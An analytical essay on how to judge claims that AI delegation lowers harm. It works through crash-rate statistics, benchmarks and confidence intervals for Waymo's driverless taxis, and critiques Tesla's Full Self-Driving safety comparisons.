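# When Delegating to AI Lowers Harm Compared with Human Alternatives

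## What a claim of lower harm compares

AI systems now make, or largely settle, many decisions that people used to make on their own, such as when a car brakes, which mammogram gets a second look, whom the police stop, and which building a missile hits. Handing over a decision in this way is called delegation. People who defend it often argue that a hospital or an army may responsibly use a system that errs less than its staff would. Comparing the two is harder than it sounds.

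The best evidence for the claim that a driverless taxi hurts fewer people than a human driver concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, examined Waymo's record from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Checking a claim like this requires identifying the system, the baseline, the outcome that counts as harm, the exposure, and the people who bear the harm.

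The system here is Waymo's software, driving with nobody at the wheel on ordinary streets in four cities, in the versions that ran up to the end of 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS summary, excluded Waymo's supervised test drives. It also excluded other companies, which publish little or nothing about their mileage. The finding therefore applies to Waymo, not to self-driving cars in general. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of fifteen recommendations for studies of this kind, warns against applying one manufacturer's result to another.

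A claim of lower harm compares the AI with a baseline, here the average local driver. That average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues note that one could instead ask how well a human could drive, which is a legitimate question with a different answer. The benchmark is the number used to represent the baseline, and it can be wrong even when the baseline is the right one. By a federal estimate, about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so a benchmark based on police records makes human drivers look safer than they are.

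"Hurts fewer people" is also imprecise about the outcome. The researchers counted vehicles in crashes where somebody was hurt, so a crash with one bruised passenger counts the same as a crash with four broken legs. The same label can also cover different events for robotaxis and human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues give the example of crashes that end with a tow truck. A robotaxi may need towing after a light knock that breaks a sensor, whereas a person would have driven home. They also caution against applying results for minor crashes to deadly ones, because the causes may differ.

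Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, women screened or strikes carried out. It has to be the same kind of activity for the AI and the humans. Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on freeways in those years, so the IIHS researchers removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human figures.

A claim of lower harm also depends on whose injuries are counted. On its safety page, Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The choice matters because a driverless taxi often carries no one. About half of the Waymo cars were empty in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough to report to police. An empty car has no passengers to injure, but that doesn't make a nearby cyclist any safer. In other fields, the people a decision protects may be entirely different from those it endangers.

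### Degrees of delegation

Specifying the system includes specifying how much of the decision a person still makes. In decision support, the AI recommends and a person formally decides. In supervised automation, the AI acts while a person watches and can step in. In full delegation, the AI acts without requiring anyone to approve or watch individual decisions, though people still build the system, set its limits and sometimes help remotely.

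Engineers have long used finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. The usual scale for cars comes from the engineering body SAE International and runs from 0 to 5. SAE calls levels 1 and 2 "Driver Support Systems" and levels 3 to 5 "Automated Driving Systems". The word "support" can mislead, because at level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, which is supervised automation and much more than advice. Waymo's taxis are at level 4, where the car needs no human driver within a set area and under set conditions.

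*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has less autonomy than a weak one that runs unattended. The same model can therefore operate at several levels of autonomy, with a different harm rate at each.

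A result at one degree of delegation is poor evidence about another because people behave differently around a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A doctor or judge who receives a recommendation may ignore it, or may accept it without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) therefore separate three questions in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and whether a person decides better with its advice. A tool that does well on one of these questions can still do badly on the next.

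Whether an algorithm makes decisions worse can depend on whether it advises a person or replaces them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a Wisconsin trial that randomized whether a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations. Seeing them did not significantly change how often the judge erred. The paper also estimates what would have happened if the court had simply followed the algorithm, and finds significantly more errors than the judge made on two of the three outcomes examined.

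### Harm rates and the role of chance

The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure:

$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{harmful events}}{\text{exposure}}$$

The rate ratio is the AI's harm rate divided by the baseline's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 0.5 means half the harm per unit of activity, and 2 means double. Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a rate ratio of 0.32.

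Calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven cars without using mileage, and it acknowledges that this method cannot show how often either kind of car crashes. If rear-end collisions make up a larger share of a robotaxi's crashes, that may be because its other crashes have become rarer. Exposure data do not guarantee a valid comparison either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that validity also depends on how researchers built the benchmark and on where and in what conditions each side operated.

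A comparison can also go wrong if its two rates use different units, which is easy to miss. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car, its rate is 1 per 100 miles, the same as each human driver's. An analyst who compares that with the 0.5 figure will wrongly conclude that the robotaxi is twice as dangerous. Counting crashed vehicles on both sides avoids this error.

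Any rate from a limited number of events is partly luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range that researchers calculate by a method which, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true value about 95% of the time. For the rate ratio of 0.32 the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40. All of it lies below 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the difference. (Waymo glosses such a result as being 95% confident that it is not due to chance. This is a common misreading, because the 95% describes how the method performs over many uses and is not the probability that one particular finding is real.)

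When events are few, the interval is wide. Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes with bicyclists, which gave a rate ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to more than three times as high, so there is too little data to tell whether the two rates differ. Rare harms take far more driving to measure than common ones. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company judged 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in minor collisions. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had only about two fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. Waymo had reached 271 million driverless miles by June 2026 but still does not report deaths as a separate outcome.

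The interval accounts only for chance. If the benchmark comes from roads that aren't comparable to those the AI drives on, more miles will narrow the interval but won't correct the error.

### Two kinds of error

A crash is a harm whoever causes it, but many other decisions can go wrong in two opposite ways, as a false positive (a false alarm) or a false negative (a miss), and the two mistakes injure different people. In breast screening, a false positive means the clinic calls a healthy woman back for more scans and perhaps a biopsy, while a false negative means a tumour keeps growing undetected. In a police facial recognition search, a false positive can put an innocent person in a cell, while a false negative leaves the offender unidentified and possibly free to hurt someone else.

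Most of these systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for acting on it. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative rather than empirical, and that seems right. Suppose an AI reader finds ten more tumours than radiologists do but sends 500 more healthy women for tests. Whether it has lowered harm depends on how many needless recalls one would accept to find one more tumour, and more data on error rates would not settle that judgement.

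Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, can be high even when a program fails to identify anyone who will reoffend. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a program that always predicts "will not reoffend" is right more than 95% of the time.

### Rate and volume

A lower harm rate does not guarantee less harm, because the amount of activity can change too:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{harm rate} \times \text{volume}$$

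Suppose that human drivers in a town injure 10 people per million miles and cover 10 million miles a year, causing 100 injuries. Driverless cars then take over and halve the rate to 5 per million miles, but rides become so cheap that people travel 30 million miles a year. The town now has 150 injuries a year, 50% more than before.

The volume effect is the change in total harm that comes from doing more or less of something. Total harm returns to its old level when volume has grown by a factor of 1 divided by the rate ratio, which is the new rate of harm divided by the old one. At half the old rate, volume can double before this happens, and at a fifth of the old rate it can grow fivefold. Waymo gets this wrong on its safety page, reasoning that because its cars prevent more than 80% of injury crashes, they would have to raise overall mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase. If robotaxis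 with a fifth of the human crash rate replaced all human driving, mileage would have to grow by 400% before crashes returned to their old level. If they replaced no human driving and only added new trips, any extra miles would add to the expected number of crashes. The net effect therefore depends on which trips the robotaxis replace as well as on their crash rate.

Teoh and colleagues point out that empty cars have fewer people on board to injure, but that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse this benefit. Harm per mile does not capture the effect of extra traffic, because it divides total harm by the miles driven. If total harm rises, the claim that the technology lowered it is false, but the technology may still be worthwhile because people value the extra trips.

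### The counterfactual

An AI lowered harm if there would have been more harm without it. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. On any given trip, either a person or a computer drives. When a judge demands cash bail from a defendant, nobody learns what that defendant would have done if released without it. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the missing outcome, and they have four main ways to find one.

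A randomized trial assigns cases at random to be handled with or without the AI. The two groups are alike on average, so the outcomes in one show what would probably have happened in the other if it had been handled the same way. Ben-Michael and colleagues could run their trial in a working court because the judge still made the final decision and they randomized only whether the judge received the AI's advice.

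Matched observation compares cases the AI handled with similar human cases, as the IIHS researchers did by city, year and road type. Any difference the researchers cannot match may still affect the result. The IIHS team, for instance, had no human mileage figures by time of day. Where such doubts remain, Scanlon and colleagues recommend testing other assumptions or choosing ones that understate the AI's safety.

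A before-and-after comparison uses the same place's earlier record to estimate what would have happened without the AI. It is cheap and often the only option, but it attributes to the AI the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as a new speed limit or a fall in crime that had already begun.

Simulation replays past events with the AI in the human's place. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results depend on how realistically the simulated road users react. Replaying human crashes also cannot reveal crashes that only the software would have.

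## Waymo's driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo's taxis are the best-measured case of full delegation. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about a third of them in Phoenix, most of the rest in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the remainder in Austin and Atlanta. By Waymo's count, the taxis had about 183 crashes that injured anybody, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 it estimates average local drivers would have had over the same distance.

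| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in the car being compared | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The method behind these figures comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer figures apply the same method to almost five times the mileage, and Waymo publishes the crash list and mileage so that anyone can redo the calculations.

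Still, Waymo was evaluating its own product, so the Insurance Institute's study matters. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than with human drivers. The result varied by city, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin.

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, too few to show whether Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers. The true rate could be anywhere from almost 90% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The San Francisco figure is harder to explain and results from how the researchers chose the human drivers for comparison.

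### Matching the roads

Both teams compare Waymo with people driving in the same areas, excluding freeways, but they define those areas differently. Teoh and colleagues used the Census Bureau's urbanised areas, which include suburbs. Waymo weights county figures by where its taxis drive. If the taxis do a tenth of their miles in one busy district, that district's human crash rate makes up a tenth of the benchmark.

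People hail taxis in crowded districts, which have more crashes per mile. In San Francisco, the IIHS benchmark for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Part of that fivefold gap comes from Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes, which raises the human figure by roughly half, and the two comparisons cover different years. Much of the rest probably comes from where the miles were driven. The IIHS result for San Francisco therefore likely understates how safe the taxis are relative to human drivers, because it compares downtown driving with driving across a whole region. But Waymo's much better result there (90% fewer injury crashes) depends heavily on a statistical adjustment.

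The gap between the two San Francisco results is smaller for injury crashes alone than in the headline figures. The IIHS rates imply that Waymo's taxis had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Neither team could adjust for some differences, including the time of day. In the IIHS study, about 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. The taxis may simply do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. If so, the missing adjustment makes them look worse than they are. Speed could instead bias the injury comparison in Waymo's favor, because slow crashes injure fewer people whoever is driving. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, though the records give no limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes.

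### Two ways to handle unreported crashes

Robotaxi companies have had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A fair comparison has to add the unreported human crashes or leave out the trivial robotaxi ones.

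Waymo scales up the human injury crash rate to account for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This is reasonable on average, but the true share may differ from city to city, and Waymo acknowledges that its confidence intervals don't capture that uncertainty. Without the correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction is still about 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, where the reductions are just as large or larger.

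The IIHS team began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with highly automated cars. Many were duplicates, since a carmaker and its subsidiary might both file a report on the same incident, and removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

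For each of the 736 crashes, the three researchers read the company's written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known company name. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, but usually didn't if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. Counting the maybes as yeses gives 159 crashes, or 22% of the total. Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159, and 64 of those happened with no driver in the car.

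The IIHS result depends on this filter, which cut the number of driverless Waymo crashes on the list from 372 to 64. With all 372 counted, the taxis would have 7.4 crashes per million miles, a rate 83% higher than that of human drivers. With only the 64 counted, their rate is 68% lower. A sceptic might reasonably question relying so heavily on three people's judgement.

By a rough calculation from the paper's numbers, human drivers would have about 203 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo's advantage would disappear if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 driverless crashes they rejected, or 45%. They checked their rejections for signs of police involvement in the federal data and found them in 16%. If the share was the same for driverless crashes and all of those should have been counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% below the human one. The researchers also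 counted every possible case against Waymo. If they had counted only the 25 definite ones, the reduction would be 88%.

The companies also write the crash accounts, and their framing could mislead readers. Almost all the accounts the IIHS team read had passages blacked out. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang had a language model code the same kind of reports, then compared its answers with a separate field on the federal form that records where on the car the contact occurred. That field implied that the automated car struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model's answers, based on the companies' prose, matched in only 7 of them. Human readers may resist such framing better than a language model does, but they had the same prose to work from.

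Waymo's injury rates for both its taxis and human drivers are around two and a half times the IIHS's figures, because Waymo counts minor injuries that the IIHS filter removes and human crashes that the police never saw. Reassuringly, the two methods still give nearly the same ratio of taxi to human injury rates, 0.18 in one and 0.19 in the other.

### The company's mileage

Both methods rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can make this comparison for rivals such as Tesla. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require companies to report mileage by month and place.

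Only a large error in the mileage would change the conclusion. The taxis' crash rate would match that of human drivers if they had driven 16 million miles in the IIHS period, less than a third of the 50 million Waymo reported. Waymo also has to give some of its figures to regulators. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, took the company's early San Francisco mileage from filings with the California Public Utilities Commission. Those are still the company's own numbers, but misstating them to a regulator is riskier than misstating them on a web page.

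### Which crashes disappear

The reductions are largest in crashes that come from careless driving, as we would expect if the taxis drive more carefully. Waymo's page shows 97% fewer injury crashes involving a single vehicle, such as running off the road into a pole, and 96% fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes are down by 93% with pedestrians and 86% with cyclists. The cyclist figure updates the IIHS study, which included only three bicycle crashes, too few to support a conclusion.

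Jang's comparison of crash types, which covers every company, is consistent with the mileage-based results, in which single-vehicle and intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. For turns across oncoming traffic, it was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. The single-vehicle finding is more reliable because Jang could check it against structured fields in the federal data, and the language model's errors biased the comparison against it. The federal form has no field for turns across traffic, so that result depends more on the model reading the reports correctly.

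Rear-end collisions have fallen least. Waymo counts 88 with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but would make up about one in six for human drivers. The other car usually seems to hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars were hit 13 times and hit another vehicle twice.

Robotaxis could contribute to that pattern by braking oddly and causing crashes for which other people get the blame, but the crash data suggest this is not common. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, does list injuries to Waymo's test drivers from sudden braking. But if abrupt stops were causing many collisions, other drivers would hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit ordinary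 cars. The IIHS team found that they did so 40% less often per mile. The confidence interval just includes no difference, so the safest reading is that the taxis are hit from behind no more often than other cars.

Police have also tended not to blame the Waymo. A local television station in Arizona spent six months collecting police reports on Waymo crashes around Phoenix, and officers blamed the Waymo in 13% of the 71 cases, according to Boing Boing (2025). The IIHS researchers, judging from the companies' accounts, thought that the Waymo was or might have been the main contributor in 16% of its driverless crashes. The main comparisons rightly ignore blame, but blame helps explain why the remaining crashes may be hard for Waymo to eliminate, since better software in the taxi does little to stop a distracted driver from hitting it from behind.

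### Empty cars

Some of Waymo's crashes hurt nobody only because the taxi was empty, and Jang measured how much this affects the comparison with human drivers. In crashes above a set severity, somebody was hurt in 66% of the human cases and 28% of the driverless ones, a gap of about 37 percentage points. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, which narrows the gap to about 22 points. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in injury severity.

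That 42% applies to how bad a crash is once it has happened. It would be a mistake to take 42% off Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, most of which comes from having fewer crashes in the first place. The IIHS data allow a rough correction. Of the 33 crashes with people aboard, 15 involved a known or possible injury. If all 64 crashes had gone the same way, there would have been about 29 such crashes where the researchers counted 21. The rate would rise from 0.42 to 0.58 per million miles, while the human rate on the same definition is 1.69. The taxis would still be about 66% better, down from 75%. (Jang warns that cars with passengers may take different routes at different times from empty ones, so this can only be approximate.)

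Waymo makes a similar point with airbags, which deploy whether or not the taxi is carrying anyone. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are down 82%, the same as injury crashes.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a way to compare drivers without deciding which minor collisions count as crashes. People have a strong reason to file a claim when a driver injures them or damages their property. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared such claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from the same areas. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) treats the claims as a stand-in for crashes that the driver caused. The taxis had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the human drivers.

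The counts are small, at nine property claims and two injury claims according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). The percentages imply that human drivers would have had around 75 and 25. Even so, Waymo reports that the differences are statistically significant.

Waymo's taxis are modern cars full of sensors, so a person in a recent car with driver aids such as automatic emergency braking might be a fairer comparison than the average driver. The researchers therefore also compared the taxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims. These figures imply that people in the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average driver. Driver aids evidently help,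 but they explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

Liability claims are also an imperfect measure of safety. They depend on who is legally responsible, so they mostly exclude crashes in which someone else runs into a Waymo. Because its taxis film their surroundings, Waymo may also be better able than an ordinary motorist to defeat doubtful claims, which would lower the count without making anyone safer. Even the second benchmark describes typical drivers of newer cars, a lower standard than the careful and competent driver used as the benchmark in some laws.

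### Why deaths are harder to compare

Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far automated cars would have to go without a single death to show that they did better. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

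$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, one wants a record so clean that cars as deadly as human drivers would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Waymo's 271 million miles fall just short of that figure, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. One was a collision in San Francisco in January 2025, which NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to a copy of the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear corner, and the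 rider fell into the road.

Waymo's own figures suggest that the total through June 2026 was not much higher. Its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, and the published percentages imply three such crashes, one around Phoenix and two in San Francisco. At most three crashes were therefore fatal, unless a case is missing because Waymo hadn't yet obtained the police report. The OECD summary, from September 2026, also mentions a fatal collision, which may be one of these or a later one.

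The benchmark also needs correcting, because the national rate counts deaths, while Waymo's record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six would be expected over 271 million miles.

Two or three fatal crashes, compared with the six expected from human drivers, is encouraging but not statistically significant. If the taxis were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes and a 15% chance of three or fewer, both above the usual 5% threshold. To get below it, Waymo would need a total of about 286 million miles with two fatal crashes, or about 352 million with three. The taxis drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the difference could become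 significant soon if deaths don't rise as fast as mileage.

The evidence on serious injuries is already strong: Waymo's taxis were in three serious-injury crashes against an expected 58, a difference that chance alone can't plausibly explain. I would still be wary of using these crashes to settle the matter sooner, if only because of the kind of crashes the three seem to be.

If Waymo's three most serious crashes include both known fatal ones, at least two of the three killed someone, compared with about one in ten for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that deaths need not fall by 95% just because serious crashes do.

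### Remote help, school buses and new software

When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, its software can request information from a remote employee, and the trip still counts as driverless. Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with good industry practice. The crash figures describe the service as it runs, staff included, so how much the remote staff contribute hardly matters for the comparison. It would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to run the same software with fewer people on call.

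Crash statistics leave out failures that don't cause a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list kept by the National Transportation Safety Board, includes a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall. Another failure that crash statistics leave out, mentioned in the OECD summary, is a taxi blocking a fire engine.

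People drive past school buses too, so these incidents don't by themselves show that Waymo is worse at this than human drivers. But one person's misjudgment of a flashing light doesn't spread to other drivers, while every car with the same software can make the same mistake. A fault in Waymo's software can recur across a whole city until engineers find it, and a bad update could introduce a new one everywhere at once. A repair can also reach every car, although the first repair may not be enough, as happened in Austin.

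Waymo's past record is a limited guide to its future safety. In a paper on insurance pricing, Jang notes that the population of human drivers changes slowly, while each software release can change the risk abruptly. More than 90% of the roughly 116 million miles in Jang's analysis came from three metropolitan areas, and none of Waymo's cities in the current comparison gets much snow. An insurer setting a price for Boston has to guess how much of the Phoenix record applies there. Jang proposes weighting cities by how similar their streets and traffic are, but calculates that Waymo would have to operate in about twelve cities before anyone could tell whether this works better than simpler methods.

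## Tesla's driver assistance and robotaxis

Tesla also publishes a safety record, and its headline figures look about as good as Waymo's. The company sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a level 2 system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road and stays responsible. In November 2025 Tesla reported that cars using FSD went 5.1 million miles between major collisions, against 699,000 for the average American vehicle (EV Insider, 2025). Tesla advertised this as seven times fewer major collisions.

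Before that report, Tesla pooled FSD with Autopilot, its simpler system for highways. The last combined figure, which Hareyan reports for the third quarter of 2025, was one crash per 6.36 million miles, nine times better than the national figure of one per 702,000. The new method excludes Autopilot and gives separate results for highways and other roads. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports a later figure of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that Tesla was again claiming a ninefold advantage by November 2026.

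### Airbags against tow trucks

Tesla mostly counts a major collision when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. For the national average, Tesla says it uses a looser test, dividing all vehicle miles driven in the US by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger car needed towing. Many cars are towed even though their airbags didn't deploy, so the national average includes crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own count.

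Federal data also include airbag deployments. For an investigation by Reuters (2026), Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former federal crash statistician, redid the older comparison using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the comparison group. The tenfold advantage that Tesla's executives had claimed fell to about threefold. A proportional correction to the later sevenfold claim would reduce it to slightly more than twofold.

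Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions. On its website, it defends the towing data as the federal source closest in severity to the crashes it counts, and notes that the data's limits could make the average too high or too low. This defense has some merit, since many crashes are never reported to the police, but it doesn't explain why Tesla didn't use the airbag figures.

The national averages for highways and for other roads are weaker still. Federal sources don't break the data down this way, so Tesla splits the overall figure in the proportions it finds among its own cars when people drive them. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions similarly.

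### New cars against the whole fleet

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, according to figures cited by Reuters. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. The size of the effect is uncertain, though Swiss Re's insurance claims data suggest it is modest.

A comparison within Tesla's own fleet removes most of the age problem. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier the company prepared to win approval for FSD in Europe, contains the North American data for January to October 2025. Cars using FSD on Tesla's newer hardware went about 5.0 million miles between major collisions, about 2.5 times the roughly 2.0 million miles for Teslas with modern safety features and a person driving.

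Those Teslas, driven manually with FSD off, went nearly three times as far between major collisions as the "average" vehicle in Tesla's comparison. The difference between counting airbag deployments and counting tow-aways could by itself account for a gap that large.

### How road mix can invent a benefit

Suppose drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 5 per million in cities, and that a driver-assistance system changes neither rate. People drive 100 million miles without the system, 25 million on freeways and 75 million in cities, and have 25 + 375 = 400 crashes. They drive another 100 million miles with it, but because they prefer to use it on freeways, 75 million are on freeways and 25 million in cities, and they have 75 + 125 = 200 crashes. The system looks twice as safe as driving without it, although it prevented no crashes and the whole difference comes from where people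 drove.

The remedy is to compare like roads with like, which is what matching does in the Waymo studies. Tesla's dossier has the figures to do it:

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, hand-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
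| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

If people had driven the FSD miles by hand, at the hand-driven collision rate for each type of road, they would have had about 753 major collisions, compared with 382 for the cars using FSD. Adjusting for road type therefore reduces FSD's advantage from 2.5 times to about 2. Road mix inflates Tesla's result much less than it does in the invented example, and the choice of benchmark distorted the result far more than road mix did.

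In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Carnegie Mellon engineering professor Phil Koopman gets a similar answer from the November 2025 report. Koopman compares Tesla's highway figure of 8.9 million miles with FSD to the 5 million for hand-driven Teslas with modern safety features. The FSD figure is 1.8 times as high, whereas Tesla's comparison with the national average gives 5.9 times.

### What could explain the rest

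A twofold difference on similar roads would be a large benefit if FSD caused it, but drivers choose when to use the system and may take over for heavy rain, low sun or a confusing junction. If the hardest tenth of the miles on every type of road produced half the crashes, and drivers did all of those miles themselves, a system with no effect would look nearly twice as safe. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether drivers are that selective, though Reuters notes research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic.

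Tesla concedes in the European dossier that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and it describes the results as "observational associations", not estimates of cause. On its public website, however, it calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable".

Handovers from FSD to the driver are another problem. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it. Tesla says this window allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take control. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD gets into a dangerous situation and the driver takes control ten seconds before the crash, Tesla's method leaves the crash out of FSD's total. The number of crashes omitted this way is unknown.

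Tesla's data may also omit some severe crashes because the impact destroys the equipment that would have reported them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. This matters more for the comparison with the national average than for the comparison with hand-driven Teslas, which can lose their data in the same way.

Koopman concludes that a fair test might or might not find FSD more dangerous than driving without it. That seems right, although the within-fleet figures are a reason to run the test. Tesla could give a randomly chosen group of owners a free trial of FSD, then compare all their crashes, whether or not the system was on, with those of other owners.

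### Why the driver belongs in the comparison

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure how safely a person and FSD drive together, not how safely FSD drives alone. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 50,000 miles, and an attentive driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. Together they would crash once every 5 million miles. If the driver relaxes and prevents only 98, the crash rate doubles even though the software hasn't changed.

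The good record therefore depends on human supervision, and people might stop supervising because the record is good. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, showed shareholders a chart in November 2025 with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes. He also told them that Tesla would probably let drivers text at the wheel within a month or two, after looking at the safety statistics. Tesla had not done so six months later.

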